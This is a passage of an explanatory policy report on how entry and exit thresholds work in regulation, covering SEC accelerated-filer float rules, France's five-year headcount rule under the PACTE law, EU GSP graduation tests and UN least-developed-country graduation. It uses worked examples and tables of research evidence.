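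### Companies that stay below $75 million

Some companies appear to manage their float to avoid the threshold. Ewens and colleagues found bunching at several float limits. French employers similarly bunch below headcount thresholds. In 2020, the SEC reviewed other research on the $75 million threshold. Two studies, covering 12 or 13 years ending in 2015, found a break in the distribution of float at $75 million. One also looked at each year separately and found no significant change in the behaviour over time.

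Related research compared companies near or below the threshold with similar companies elsewhere. Those near it were more likely to release bad news in the second quarter, when their float is valued. They were also more likely to increase payouts to shareholders, cut investment or raise insiders' shareholdings, all of which can reduce the float. Timing bad news costs a company little, but cutting investment to keep the share price down could cost shareholders far more than an audit.

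One study used companies' avoidance of the threshold to estimate that the attestation costs companies near it roughly $1 million to $2 million a year, net of any benefits. The SEC warned that the method for converting avoidance into dollars may be unreliable.

The evidence for later years is less clear. When a group of accounting and law professors asked whether companies were still bunching, SEC staff plotted companies' 2018 floats, leaving out banks and some investment vehicles, and concluded that there "may be some" bunching below $75 million. An outside analysis of 2017 data found none. The SEC attributed most of the difference to the outside analysis's sample, which was about half the size because it left out all financial institutions and every company with a market value above $150 million. The SEC's larger sample seems more reliable, but one year's chart is weak evidence, and the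 agency did not base its conclusions on it.

Even clear bunching would not prove that the attestation is a waste of money, because managers may want to avoid an auditor's scrutiny for reasons that shareholders would dislike. Until 2018, companies that crossed $75 million also lost the right to make shorter disclosures, which gave them a second reason to stay below it. Another study in the SEC review estimated that exempting non-accelerated filers had saved them $388 million in audit fees but cost them $719 million in lower earnings, both in present value. If so, investors may benefit from the extra years of attestation that a lower exit threshold imposes.

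### Does a lower exit strengthen the incentive to stay out?

In principle it should, for companies that are still outside. Suppose a company's float varies around $70 million, with independent annual errors that have a standard deviation of $10 million. It has a 31% chance of reaching $75 million in any one year. Once it has entered, how long it stays on average depends heavily on the exit threshold.

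| Exit threshold | Chance of leaving each year | Average stay |
|---|---|---|
| $75 million | 69% | 1.4 years |
| $60 million | 16% | 6.3 years |
| $50 million | 2.3% | 44 years |

If the attestation costs the company $1 million a year net of any benefits, a single chance crossing in June costs it about $1.4 million under a single threshold and $6.3 million under the current rule. The company therefore has reason to spend much more to prevent a crossing under the current rule. The 44-year figure is unrealistic, since no company's float stays around the same value for that long, but it shows how quickly the cost of a crossing rises as the gap between the entry and exit thresholds widens.

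A lower exit threshold gives most companies already in the category less reason to reduce their float. Under a single threshold of $75 million, a company with a float of $78 million could leave the category by cutting its float by about 4%. With the exit threshold at $60 million, it would need to cut it by 23%, which few managers would attempt. Because companies outside the category have more reason to stay below the entry threshold, bunching just below $75 million could rise or fall overall. Some of it might move to just below $60 million, among companies that want to leave.

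The research in the SEC's review does not settle whether the exit threshold affects avoidance, because it examines avoidance of the $75 million threshold without comparing different exit thresholds. The year-by-year study found no significant change in avoidance, using data from before and after the end of 2005, when the SEC replaced the old two-year condition with the $50 million exit threshold. This is slight evidence against a strong effect, but the data include at most three years from before the change, when the attestation was new.

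The 2020 rule that narrowed the gap between the thresholds also exempted most low-revenue companies, which removed their reason to stay below $75 million. A fall in bunching after 2020 would therefore be weak evidence of the exit threshold's effect. A more convincing test would separate companies by their previous status and check whether those outside the category bunch below $75 million and those already in it bunch below $60 million.

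### The proposal to replace the gap

The SEC proposes a single $2 billion threshold for large accelerated filers, with no separate exit threshold. A company would change status only after its public float had been across the threshold for two consecutive years. Companies would calculate their float each year using the average share price over the last ten trading days of the second quarter. The proposal would eliminate the accelerated filer and smaller reporting company categories and exempt all companies other than large accelerated filers from the attestation requirement.

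The agency favors dropping separate exit thresholds because they have made the rules complicated and because it believes two years of readings would deal with volatility "more meaningfully" while giving companies and investors at least a year's warning of any change.

In the SEC's example, a company with floats of $1.9 billion in 2025, $2.3 billion in 2026 and $1.9 billion in 2027 stays outside the category in all three years and could enter at the end of 2029 at the earliest. If its 2027 float were $2.5 billion, it would enter that year and remain until at least the end of 2029. A two-year test at $75 million would also have kept the company in the earlier table outside for all five years.

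A company that enters the accelerated category and then settles at $70 million stays in it indefinitely under the current rule, but would leave after two years under a two-year test. A company that drops to $40 million for a single year and then recovers leaves the category under the current rule, but would stay in it under the two-year test. The two-year test seems better suited to share prices, which often swing widely.

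The ten-day average contributes much less. It limits the effect of an unusual price on the measuring day, since a 20% jump lasting one day would raise the average by only 2%, but it hardly affects longer swings. If daily price changes are independent and add up to a volatility of 40% a year, the change from one year's ten-day average to the next still has a standard deviation of 39.7%.

A two-year test could also make the threshold easier to avoid. Under the current rule, a company that wants to stay out must keep its float below the threshold every June. Under the proposal, it would have to do so only every second June, because one low reading restarts the count.

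The SEC would raise the minimum reporting period from 12 months to 60, whatever the company's float, so even a company that listed at $50 billion would have five years before the full duties applied. The agency says this would affect only a small group of companies, and has asked whether the very largest newcomers need so long.

Most of the criticism concerns how many companies would escape the duties. The share of companies in the top category would fall from 35.4% to 19.2%, although those remaining would still account for 93.5% of public float. University of Miami law professor Georgiev (2026) supports simpler categories but opposes the proposal as drafted. Georgiev argues that Congress gave new companies lighter duties as a temporary on-ramp, whereas the SEC would make them permanent for any company that stays below the threshold. As with Silicon Valley Bank, the level of the threshold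 has a larger effect than the device that smooths it.

The SEC took comments until 20 July 2026 and had not adopted the changes by the end of October. It asked whether to keep a lower exit threshold, and at what value. The present ratio of 80% would put the exit at $1.6 billion. The same percentage gap would probably work better at that level than it does at $75 million, because the shares of larger companies are usually less volatile. At 20% volatility, a company that had just entered would have a 13% chance of leaving at the next test, compared with 29% at 40% volatility.

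## The five-year headcount rule in France

French employment law imposes certain duties on a company only after five years at or above a headcount threshold, but lifts them after one year below it. The PACTE law of May 2019, a broad reform meant to help companies grow, introduced this rule, which has applied since January 2020. The SEC's proposed test would require two years of readings in either direction, while the Digital Services Act and the Fed's $100 billion category both make leaving slower than entering. The French rule makes leaving faster, so a company whose headcount stays near the threshold will usually be exempt from the duties.

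### Duties inside and outside the rule

French employers take on more duties as their headcount grows, and the PACTE law grouped most of the thresholds at 11, 50 and 250 employees. Managers tend to see 50 as the hardest to cross. At that size a company must share profits with its employees and contribute to housing costs, and its staff committee gains wider powers.

Under Article L130-1 of the Social Security Code, quoted in Soulier Avocats' *Loi Pacte*, an upward crossing counts only when the threshold "has been reached or exceeded for five consecutive calendar years". A full calendar year below the threshold frees the employer from the duty attached to it, and the duty returns only after five more years at or above the threshold, according to an official evaluation, *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif* (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, 2025). Economie.gouv.fr's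 *Seuils sociaux* explains that the count also restarts if a company drops below the threshold before completing its five years.

Outside the Social Security Code, the rule covers only thresholds whose legal text expressly refers to that code's headcount, according to Ucanss' *Harmonisation des seuils sociaux instituée par la Loi Pacte* (2019). This excludes several duties that are very important to employees.

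| Duty | Employees | Five-year rule |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory profit-sharing | 50 | Yes |
| Employer's housing contribution | 50 | Yes |
| Employing disabled workers | 20 | Yes |
| Higher training levy | 11 | Yes |
| Elected staff committee | 11 | No |
| Union delegate | 50 | No |
| Work-accident insurance rates | 20 and 150 | No |

A company must set up a staff committee after only 12 consecutive months with 11 employees, according to Profession Sport & Loisirs (2025). Work-accident rates depend on the latest known annual headcount. A company that grows past 50 employees can therefore have a union delegate years before it has to share its profits.

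The headcount for the five-year rule is itself an average. Bulletin officiel de la sécurité sociale's *Comptabilisation des effectifs* (2022) sets the figure for each year as the average of the monthly headcounts in the previous calendar year, leaving out months with no employees. A company with 3 employees from January to March, 6 in April and 4 for the rest of the year has a headcount of 47 / 12, or 3.91, for the following year. The social security agencies calculate this figure from payroll declarations and send it to the company. In a merger, a single month's headcount replaces the average, so if a company takes over another's staff in May, its headcount on 31 May applies from the start of that month until December.

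### One company over nine years

Suppose a company's legal headcounts for nine successive years are 48, 52, 53, 49, 51, 52, 54, 55 and 56.

| Year | Legal headcount | Consecutive years at 50 or more | Duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 52 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 53 | 2 | No |
| 4 | 49 | 0 | No |
| 5 | 51 | 1 | No |
| 6 | 52 | 2 | No |
| 7 | 54 | 3 | No |
| 8 | 55 | 4 | No |
| 9 | 56 | 5 | No |
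| 10 | 50 or more | 6 | Yes |

The duties begin in year 10. If the headcount in year 4 had been 50 instead of 49, they would have begun three years earlier, in year 7. If the nine figures were the average numbers of people actually employed in each year, every figure would count as the legal headcount for the next year, and the duties would begin in year 11.

The previous rule was much quicker. From 2001 until the PACTE law, a company that had more than 50 employees for 12 months, not necessarily consecutive, within the previous three years then had one year to comply. Under that rule, this company would almost certainly have had the duties by the start of year 4.

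If the headcount falls to 49 in year 11, the duties stop after one year and cannot return before year 17. The five-year condition prevents companies from moving rapidly in and out of the category, since a company that leaves must wait at least five more years to return. But that wait also keeps out many companies that belong in the category.

The next table shows how strong this effect is for companies whose size fluctuates around a steady level, assuming independent yearly errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 employees. The last column shows the results under the reverse rule, where a company is covered after one year with 50 or more employees and released after five consecutive years below 50.

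| Steady size | Share of time covered, single threshold | Five years to enter, one to leave | One year to enter, five to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 34% | 0.5% | 88% |
| 51 | 66% | 12% | 99.5% |
| 52 | 79% | 30% | Almost 100% |
| 55 | 98% | 89% | Almost 100% |

A company with a steady size of 51 should be in the category, but the French rule covers it only 12% of the time. The figure is higher for real headcounts, which are more stable from year to year than this calculation assumes. Nearly all the errors still favour the employer, while the reverse rule would shift them towards favouring the employees almost every time.

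### Dipping below the line on purpose

While the bill was under debate in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, members of parliament warned in one amendment that companies would drop below the threshold in some years to reset the count and never reach the sixth year. El Guerrab, Brial and Pancher (2019) made the same objection in *Amendement n° 520*. Both amendments would have cut the five years to three. Bouillon, Bricout and colleagues wanted to slow exit instead, by requiring three consecutive years below the threshold. The law kept five years for entry and one for exit.

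A company just above the threshold can dip below it at little cost. With 51 employees, it has to lower its annual average by just over one. Leaving two posts vacant for seven months lowers the average by 14 / 12, or 1.17, to 49.83, and the company needs to do this only once every five years. A company with 60 employees would have to do without more than ten people for a whole year, which would usually cost more than the duties. The loophole is therefore most useful to companies that have stopped growing, although the reform was meant to help those that want to grow.

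### What the bunching below 50 was worth

The reform responded to a long-standing belief that French companies stop at 49 employees to avoid the duties that start at 50. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) provides the best-known estimate of the damage. It uses tax data on French firms from 1995 to 2007, and its main sample is manufacturers in 2000.

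The method relies on a power law. If you plot the number of firms against their size on logarithmic axes, the points usually fall close to a straight line. In the French tax data, the line has a bulge just below 50 employees and a dip just above, then continues at a lower level. A one-off cost of crossing the threshold would produce only the bulge and the dip. The lower line among larger firms suggests a cost that rises with every employee.

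Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties work like a 2.3% tax on labour at firms with 50 or more employees, partly offset by a negative fixed cost equal to almost one worker's annual pay. The net cost is about a fifth of one worker's annual pay at 50 employees, and roughly €14,000 a year at 59. The tax estimate ranged from 0.7% to 5.9%, depending on how quickly they assumed extra workers become less productive as a firm expands.

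Garicano and colleagues put the cost to the whole economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Lost output accounts for only 0.02 percentage points of the lower figure. The rest is what firms spend on complying, which they count as waste. They defend this by pointing out that wages don't drop above the threshold, whereas one would expect a drop if employees valued the protections enough to accept less pay. They acknowledge that the duties could also have wider benefits, such as fewer accidents for the public health system to pay for.

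### Real employees and declared ones

The spike at 49 depends on the data source. Insee, the French statistics office, found companies clustered below 10, 20 and 50 employees in tax returns, where employers state their own headcount. When Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated headcount from payroll records, which list every employee and carry heavy fines for errors, the spike disappeared.

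They then compared the two figures for each company. The share of companies that declared too few employees jumped from about 50% to 70% once the real number reached 50. Careless counting does not easily explain the pattern among these companies. Understating by exactly one employee became much more common at a real size of 50, understating by two at 51, and so on, each time leaving a declared headcount of 49.

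A false figure on the tax return carries little risk, because the tax authority doesn't use it. It can still help an employer avoid duties, since it is often the only figure that unions and employees can find. Askenazy and colleagues found that the share of companies with an active works council, or an attempt to elect one, rose from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount passed 49, but there was almost no jump when the real headcount passed 49. Profit-sharing payments followed the same pattern. Companies that understated their size grew about as fast afterwards as those that didn't.

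Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting explained their results. France had 2,190 inspectors checking firms in 2009. Annual hours per worker also rose from around 1,650 to 1,710 just below the threshold, which suggests that some firms had existing staff work longer instead of hiring. The paper's estimates were similar with payroll data, because they depend more on the drop in the number of firms above the threshold than on the spike just below it.

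Both findings can be partly right. The evidence that many companies reporting 49 employees actually had more is very strong, but the threshold could still slow growth less sharply across a wider range of company sizes. The cost estimate is harder to defend because it assumes that firms above the threshold bear the full duties, and many evidently did not.

### Little sign of an effect by 2022

The official evaluation by Mikayelyan and colleagues covers 2015 to 2022 and uses both kinds of data. The middle column below shows the ratio of companies with 50 or 51 employees to companies with 48 or 49, so a rising ratio means less bunching. The last column shows an estimate of how many more companies have 30 to 49 full-time-equivalent employees than a power law predicts.

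| Year | Ratio in tax returns | Excess companies in payroll data |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.39 | 4,372 |
| 2017 | 0.38 | 4,282 |
| 2018 | 0.41 | 4,137 |
| 2019 | 0.45 | 4,552 |
| 2020 | 0.48 | 3,649 |
| 2021 | 0.50 | 4,355 |
| 2022 | 0.52 | 4,792 |

Bunching in tax returns began to fall before the rule applied. The ratio rose by 0.07 in the two years to 2019 and by another 0.07 in the three years after that. The evaluation suggests that the five-year rule may have made managers less anxious about declaring their company's true size. Its second explanation fits the dates better. Since 2018 the social security agencies have been sending companies an official headcount, and employers may be copying it.

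The payroll data show no marked pile-up of companies just below 50 employees in any year, before or after the reform. The wider excess of companies with 30 to 49 employees fell in 2020, then rose above its 2019 level. The threshold may not be the cause of this excess, because company sizes might not follow a perfect power law even without it. The evaluation found no sign that companies got around the threshold by creating subsidiaries, replacing workers with machines or using trainees, but it lacked suitable data on subcontracting.

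The pandemic makes simple comparisons over time unreliable. Among companies present throughout the period, employment fell by 2% in 2020, then rose by 8% in 2021 and 5% in 2022. The share of companies with 46 to 49 employees that had reached 50 three years later was 47% in 2022, compared with 41% in 2019. Mikayelyan and colleagues attribute such increases mainly to the strong job market.

Comparing neighbouring sizes removes some of the pandemic's effect, as it presumably hit companies with 48 and 58 employees in much the same way.

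| Three years ending in | Companies of 46–49 reaching 50 | Companies of 56–59 reaching 60 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 39% | 48% | 9 points |
| 2019 | 41% | 46% | 5 points |
| 2020 | 37% | 41% | 4 points |
| 2021 | 44% | 48% | 4 points |
| 2022 | 47% | 51% | 4 points |

Most of the narrowing came before 2020. If the rule had led many companies to grow past the threshold, the gap should have shrunk further in 2021 and 2022, when a company could cross it without taking on the covered duties for five years. It didn't, which is modest evidence against a large effect. A small effect could easily go undetected in these figures. The requirements for a staff committee and union delegate also still take effect on the old, faster schedule, and some managers may fear these more than profit-sharing.

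No company could complete its five years under the new rule before the end of 2024, so data that stop in 2022 can't show whether companies deliberately drop below the threshold in the fourth or fifth year. Payroll records from 2024 onwards could show this. If the members of parliament were right, companies with slightly more than 50 employees will fall below 50 unusually often just before their count is complete.

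### Room to grow and protections that arrive late

The government defended the rule as protection for companies whose headcounts fluctuate. A company that hires five people for a large order may not need them two years later, and setting up a profit-sharing scheme for that period would be wasteful. Askenazy and colleagues expected the reform to reduce the motive for understating headcounts. Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties cost a firm with 59 employees €14,000 a year, so a five-year delay would save it at most €70,000, and less in practice because the rule does not cover several of the duties.

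Five years is longer than it takes to tell whether a company has grown only because of a temporary order. A company that reaches 50 employees and grows by 20% a year has about 124 five years later, when profit-sharing becomes compulsory. Anyone who joins when the company reaches 50 and leaves within five years never benefits from the obligation. Employees can also lose profit-sharing they already have, because a single year with 49 employees allows the employer to stop it for at least six years. A later amendment in the Assemblée nationale described the five-year rule as a major failing in the profit-sharing system.

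The same delay affects people the company has not hired. GHR's *Obligation d'emploi des travailleurs handicapés (OETH)* gives the example of an employer that grows from 19 employees in 2021 to 30 in 2022. The employer is then 50% above the threshold for the duty to employ disabled workers, but the duty cannot apply before 2027.

A three-year test for both entry and exit would have combined the two kinds of amendment and filtered out most temporary hiring with less harm to employees. The company in the nine-year example would have taken on its duties in year 8 instead of year 10, and a single year at 49 employees would no longer have released it.

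## Three-year tests and transition periods in EU trade preferences

France's five-year rule delays new obligations for growing companies, while the EU's Generalised Scheme of Preferences (GSP) delays the loss of a benefit for developing countries that are getting richer. Since 1971 the EU has charged lower tariffs on imports from poorer countries without requiring them to lower their own. A country loses these preferences once its income has been high enough for several years, and it can lose them earlier for a group of products in which it has become very competitive. The EU calls both kinds of loss "graduation" and uses a consecutive-period rule for countries and an averaging window for products.

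The European Parliament approved a new version of the scheme in April 2026 (European Commission, *New Generalised Scheme of Preferences approved for application in 2027*, 2026). The EU published it on EUR-Lex, its legal database, on 22 June. It applies from 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2012 regulation.

### The three arrangements

The country counts below come from EEAS's *The New EU Generalised Scheme of Preferences* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's diplomatic service.

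| Arrangement | Countries | Who qualifies | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GSP | 11 | Countries with low or lower-middle incomes | Zero on non-sensitive goods, reduced on sensitive ones |
| GSP+ | 8 | Standard beneficiaries with a narrow range of exports that put 32 international conventions into practice | Zero on about two thirds of product lines |
| Everything But Arms (EBA) | 46 | Countries on the UN's list of least developed countries | Zero on everything except arms |

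Sensitive goods are those that compete more directly with EU producers. The standard arrangement cuts most tariffs on these goods by 3.5 percentage points, and tariffs on textiles and clothing by a fifth. If the normal duty on a shirt is 12%, an exporter in a standard GSP country pays 9.6%, and one in an EBA country pays nothing.

### Three years above the income line

Under Article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on applying a generalised scheme of tariff preferences* (2026), a country loses the standard preferences once the World Bank has classified it as upper-middle-income or high-income for three consecutive years. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 978/2012* (2012) set the same test. The test also applies to GSP+ countries, but not to least developed countries.

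A single year back in a lower income group breaks the run, and the country qualifies again. It therefore takes three years to lose the preferences and one to regain them, which favours countries near the line just as the French rule favours employers. Suppose a country's true income is slightly above the line, so that the country has a 65.5% chance of being above it in any one year. Under a one-year test, it would qualify for the preferences 34.5% of the time. Under the three-year test, it would qualify 72% of the time, because the chance of three high years in a row is 0.655³, or 28%. Real incomes persist from year to year, so real countries would switch less often under either test.

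The 2026 regulation changes when a country loses its preferences. Under the 2012 rule, a country kept them for one year after the Commission's decision entered into force. It now keeps them until 1 January of the second year after the one in which it fails the test. The EU calls this a one-year transition, although it lasts about 18 months when the World Bank publishes the third classification in July. According to Article 5, the transition is meant to give the country and its traders time for "orderly adaptation".

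### Indonesia's exit

Indonesia is the largest economy to go through this process recently. GSP Hub's *Indonesia* puts the country's income at $4,925 per person in 2024. In 2025 the EU imported €17.7 billion of Indonesian goods, including €6.2 billion under the scheme, which made Indonesia the second-largest standard beneficiary after India.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | The World Bank moves Indonesia into the upper-middle-income group |
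| July 2021 | The World Bank moves it back to the lower-middle-income group |
| July 2023 | First upper-middle-income classification of the current run |
| July 2024 | Second |
| July 2025 | Third |
| 29 September 2025 | The Commission decides to remove Indonesia |
| 9 December 2025 | The decision appears in the EU's Official Journal |
| 1 January 2027 | The preferences end |

The three-year test prevents countries from losing their preferences after a brief rise in income. Indonesia, for example, only just crossed the World Bank's income threshold in 2020, and the pandemic then reduced its income. With a one-year test and the present timetable, it would have been due to lose its preferences in January 2022, six months after the World Bank had moved it back down, and the Commission would have had to remove the country and then restore it.

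Indonesia's current run above the income line was a lasting change, and the three-year test delayed the loss of its preferences. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1951* (2025) cites the classifications of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Britain is ending its own preferences for Indonesia on the same day as the EU, but its notice, *Country Graduation from the Developing Countries Trading Scheme* (2026), cites 2022, 2023 and 2024. These are probably the same three classifications, dated differently, since the World Bank bases each year's classification on income in the year before. If so, Indonesia's income passed the line in 2022, and its tariffs rise at the start of 2027.

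Under the 2012 rule, the one-year wait would have ended in December 2026. The Commission chose 1 January 2027 instead. It explained in a memorandum, *amending Annexes II, IV and VII to Regulation (EU) No 978/2012* (2025), that having every exit fall on the same date gives traders more certainty and means the Commission does not have to recalculate other thresholds several times a year. The new rule would have produced the same date for Indonesia, but the date no longer depends on how quickly the Commission acts. If the decision had appeared in February 2026, the old one-year wait would have run into 2027, and rounding up to the next 1 January would have given Indonesia another year of lower tariffs.

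Vietnam and five other countries have left the GSP since 2019, according to GSP Hub's *Country Info*, and all six were still outside it in January 2026. This is consistent with a test that removes only countries whose income has risen permanently, though some had other reasons for leaving, such as a trade agreement with the EU.

### A share of imports instead of an income

Product graduation applies only to standard GSP countries. For each section of goods, such as footwear or plastics, the EU calculates a country's share of EU imports from all GSP countries. If the country's share over three years exceeds a threshold, its exporters lose the preference for the whole section.

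| Rule | 2012 regulation | 2026 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Period measured | Average of three years | Average of three years |
| Review | Every three years | Every three years |
| Most sections | 17.5% at first, 57% from 2015 | 47% |
| Textiles and clothing | 14.5% at first, 47.2% from 2015 | 37% |
| Plants, oils and fats, minerals | 17.5% | 17.5% |

The original thresholds are in a Commission document published by the Austrian Parliament. In 2015 the Commission raised the general threshold from 17.5% to 57% to keep the test equally strict after China, Thailand, Ecuador and the Maldives left the scheme. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/1978* (2015) calculated that imports from the remaining countries were only 30.71% of the earlier total. Each remaining country's share therefore more than tripled without any change in its exports. The new threshold is the old one divided by that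 proportion (17.5 / 0.3071 = 57). For plants, oils and minerals, the total had hardly changed, so the Commission kept the existing threshold.

The cut to 47% is a real tightening. GSP Hub's *A new GSP framework* explains that the Commission wanted to focus the preferences on less competitive products and the countries that need them most. Indonesia's departure will shrink the total again, and the Commission can adjust the thresholds when countries leave.

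### One exceptional year

Article 8, the regulation's binding text, applies the graduation criteria to a three-year average. Recital 28, in the explanatory preamble, describes a section that meets the criteria over three consecutive years, which sounds like a consecutive-period rule. The recital justifies the three years as "eliminating the effect of large and exceptional variations in the import statistics", but an average only reduces the effect of an exceptional year.

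Suppose floods close shoe factories in one GSP country for a year, and European buyers move their orders to another. The table shows EU footwear imports from the second country.

| Year | From this country | From all GSP countries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €400 million | €1,000 million | 40% |
| 2 | €560 million | €1,000 million | 56% |
| 3 | €410 million | €1,000 million | 41% |
| All three | €1,370 million | €3,000 million | 45.7% |

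If the test used annual data, the country would be well above the 47% threshold in the second year, and its shoemakers would lose their preference because of a flood elsewhere. The three-year average stays below the threshold, so they keep the preference.

A larger shock would still cause graduation. If the first and third years stay the same, the average exceeds 47% when the middle year's share exceeds 60%. Under the old threshold of 57%, the middle year's share would have had to exceed 90%, so the lower threshold also makes the test more sensitive to exceptional years. Under a true consecutive-period rule, a single year above the threshold would not cause graduation, however high the share.

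Prices also matter, because the natural reading of Article 8 is that it averages the value of imports, not the yearly percentages. If higher prices doubled all import values in the second year, the country's share that year would still be 56%, but the year would count for half of the three-year total instead of a third. The overall share would be 1,930 / 4,000, or 48.3%, and the country would graduate. For goods with volatile prices, such as minerals and vegetable oils, years with high prices therefore have more influence on the result.

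Reviewing sections only every three years adds at least as much stability as averaging their shares. Suppose a section's true share is 45%, and each year's figure includes an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the EU tested each year separately, the section would change status about every two years. With a three-year average recalculated annually, it would change about every five years. If the average is tested only once every three years, as the EU does, it would change about every eight years.

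### Tariffs based on old trade

The drawback is a very long lag between the trade data and the suspensions based on it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1909* (2025) uses data from 2021–2023 to suspend preferences from 2026 to 2028. The Commission based the suspensions for 2023–2025 on data from 2018–2020, which included the first year of the pandemic.

Suppose a section's share rises permanently from 50% to 65%, against the old threshold of 57%. If the rise comes at the start of 2022, the average for 2021–2023 is 60%, and the preference ends four years later, in January 2026. If it comes at the start of 2023, the average is only 55%, so the section passes the review and, on the same timetable, keeps its preference until January 2029, six years after the rise. The Commission also restores preferences on this timetable, so an industry that collapses just after a review can go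 without its preference for years.

The list for 2026–2028 will end early because the 2012 regulation expires on 1 January 2027 and the Commission has to draw up a new list under the lower thresholds. The current list suspends preferences for twelve product sections from India, four from Indonesia and one from Kenya. Indonesia and Kenya are not beneficiaries under the new regulation. The standard GSP countries other than India are mostly small economies such as Vanuatu and Tajikistan, so product graduation will mainly affect India from 2027.

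Accounts disagree about the effect on India. Deccan Chronicle's *GSP suspension affects 87 pc of EU exports* cites an estimate by the Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian think tank, that 87% of India's exports to the EU now face higher tariffs. Outlook Business' *European Union Suspends GSP Export Benefits; India Says No Impact on Shipments* reported that the government denied any impact on shipments, while exporters expected one. The 87% figure may be too high. Deccan Chronicle's report lists clothing among the affected products, but the Commission suspended the preference for textiles but not for clothing. Many of the other suspended sections had also been on the previous list, so their exporters were already paying the full tariff.

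### Where a single year is enough

The three-year average gives a large textile exporter little protection against an exceptional year. Under Article 33, the Commission removes the preferences on textiles, clothing and ethanol if a country's share passes a threshold in a single calendar year. The thresholds are the same as in product graduation, 37% for textiles and for clothing and 47% for ethanol. A country is exempt if it supplies no more than 6% of the EU's total imports of the goods. This rule protects European producers from sudden competition, and a three-year average would respond too late to do that.

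The new regulation also has an automatic limit on rice, with a threshold based on a country's average exports to the EU over ten years. If imports in any later year exceed that average by at least 45%, the lower tariff ends immediately for the rest of the year, and a quota applies the next year. For Cambodia in 2027, the average is 216,047 tonnes, so the limit is about 313,000 tonnes.

A ten-year average is a stable benchmark when a country's exports stay roughly level, but it falls far behind when they are growing. If rice exports grow by a steady 8% a year, they are always 49% above the average of the previous ten years. The rule would treat this as a surge, although exports grew no faster than usual in any year.

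### Three more years for the poorest countries

Countries that leave the UN's list of least developed countries keep their EBA preferences for another three years. They have more to lose than Indonesia did, because the duty on the shirt in the earlier example would rise from zero to 9.6% if the country moves to standard GSP, or to 12% if it doesn't qualify for that. Equatorial Guinea lost both EBA and standard GSP on the same day in 2021.

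Under the 2012 regulation, the three years ran from the date the Commission's removal decision entered into force; under the 2026 regulation, they run from the date the country leaves the UN category. São Tomé and Príncipe left the category on 13 December 2024, but the decision entered into force almost a year later. After rounding to the next 1 January, its duty-free access ends in January 2029, just over four years after it left. Under the new rule, the three years would have ended in December 2027. The change therefore gives countries leaving the category somewhat less time but makes the end date easier to predict.

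Countries leaving EBA gain easier access to GSP+, which would keep most of their tariffs at zero. The old rules excluded countries with too large a share of the EU's imports from GSP countries, but the new regulation drops this condition. GSP Hub had warned that it would keep Bangladesh out, causing a substantial loss of trade and a serious shock to its economy. However, the single-year limit on clothing applies to GSP+ countries and not to EBA ones. Bangladesh exports so much clothing that it might well exceed the limit, and it would then lose its most important preference even after joining GSP+.

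### How much notice exporters need

The case for a long transition is that exporters make commitments years ahead. A factory that is profitable when its goods enter the EU duty-free may be unprofitable at the full tariff, and its owners need time to find other markets or cut costs. Workers can lose their jobs if buyers switch suppliers suddenly. A known end date also helps investment before graduation, since a company can calculate how many years of lower tariffs it will have.

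The EU does not apply this reasoning consistently.

| Reason for losing a preference | Minimum notice under the 2026 regulation |
|---|---|
| Leaving the least developed category | 3 years |
| A trade agreement with the EU | 2 years |
| Three years of higher income | 1 year |
| Product graduation | Until the next 1 January |
| One-year limit on textiles, clothing or ethanol | 2 months |
| Limit on rice | None |

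The Commission published the current list of graduated products on 25 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, which gave an Indian plastics manufacturer 14 weeks to prepare. An Indonesian plastics manufacturer, which loses its preference because of its country's income, had more than a year, although the two have much the same investments to protect. Both could have seen the change coming, the Indian manufacturer from trade figures that had been public for a year and the Indonesian one from the World Bank's classifications.

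Long notice disadvantages other developing countries. The EU justifies graduation in Recital 10 by arguing that preferences for richer countries increase the competitive pressure on exports from poorer ones. On non-sensitive goods, Indonesia and a least developed country such as Malawi both pay no duty, so Malawi has no tariff advantage until Indonesia leaves the scheme. On sensitive goods, Malawi already has an advantage, which grows when Indonesia returns to the full rate. If the preference saves 3.5 percentage points on all €6.2 billion of Indonesia's eligible exports, each extra year saves about €217 million in duty.

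Poorer countries would not necessarily gain much from a faster exit. A European buyer who leaves Indonesia might choose Vietnam, which has left the scheme but still gets lower tariffs, and many least developed countries don't make the same goods. The case for a faster exit is strongest for simple products that several poor countries already export, such as clothing.

The three-year test and the transition period also overlap, because both give exporters some warning. Indonesia will have been in the higher income group for three and a half years when its preferences end. But its exporters could not be sure of the outcome until the third classification, particularly after what happened in 2021. The EU could give a conditional notice after the second classification and, if the third confirmed it, end the preferences on the next 1 January. Indonesia would then have been warned in July 2024 and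 lost its preferences in January 2026, a year earlier than under the current rules. Exporters would have had almost 18 months to prepare.

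## Leaving the UN list of least developed countries

The EU gives its lowest tariffs to countries on the UN's list of least developed countries. Leaving that list takes longer than any exit described so far. A country has to qualify at two reviews three years apart, then normally spends three more years preparing to leave. The UN uses all four devices: an average of income, separate exit thresholds, a consecutive-period rule and a grace period. The General Assembly can also extend the grace period while it is running, as it did for Bangladesh and Nepal in October 2026, less than four weeks before they were due to leave.

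The UN created the category in 1971, with 25 members, for poor countries that face lasting obstacles to development. The list now has 43. Besides lower tariffs, members get easier terms under some trade rules, a larger claim on aid, discounts on their UN contributions and paid travel for up to five delegates to the General Assembly.

### Income, human assets and vulnerability

The UN Committee for Development Policy, a group of 24 independent experts, reviews all developing countries every three years. Its *Handbook on the Least Developed Country Category* (2024) sets out the committee's three criteria. The first is gross national income per person, the total income of a country's residents divided by its population. The second, the human assets index, combines six indicators of health and education, such as child mortality, stunting and adult literacy, into a score from 0 to 100. The third,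 the economic and environmental vulnerability index, does the same with eight indicators, including dependence on a few exports, unstable harvests and the number of disaster victims. A higher score on this index means greater vulnerability.

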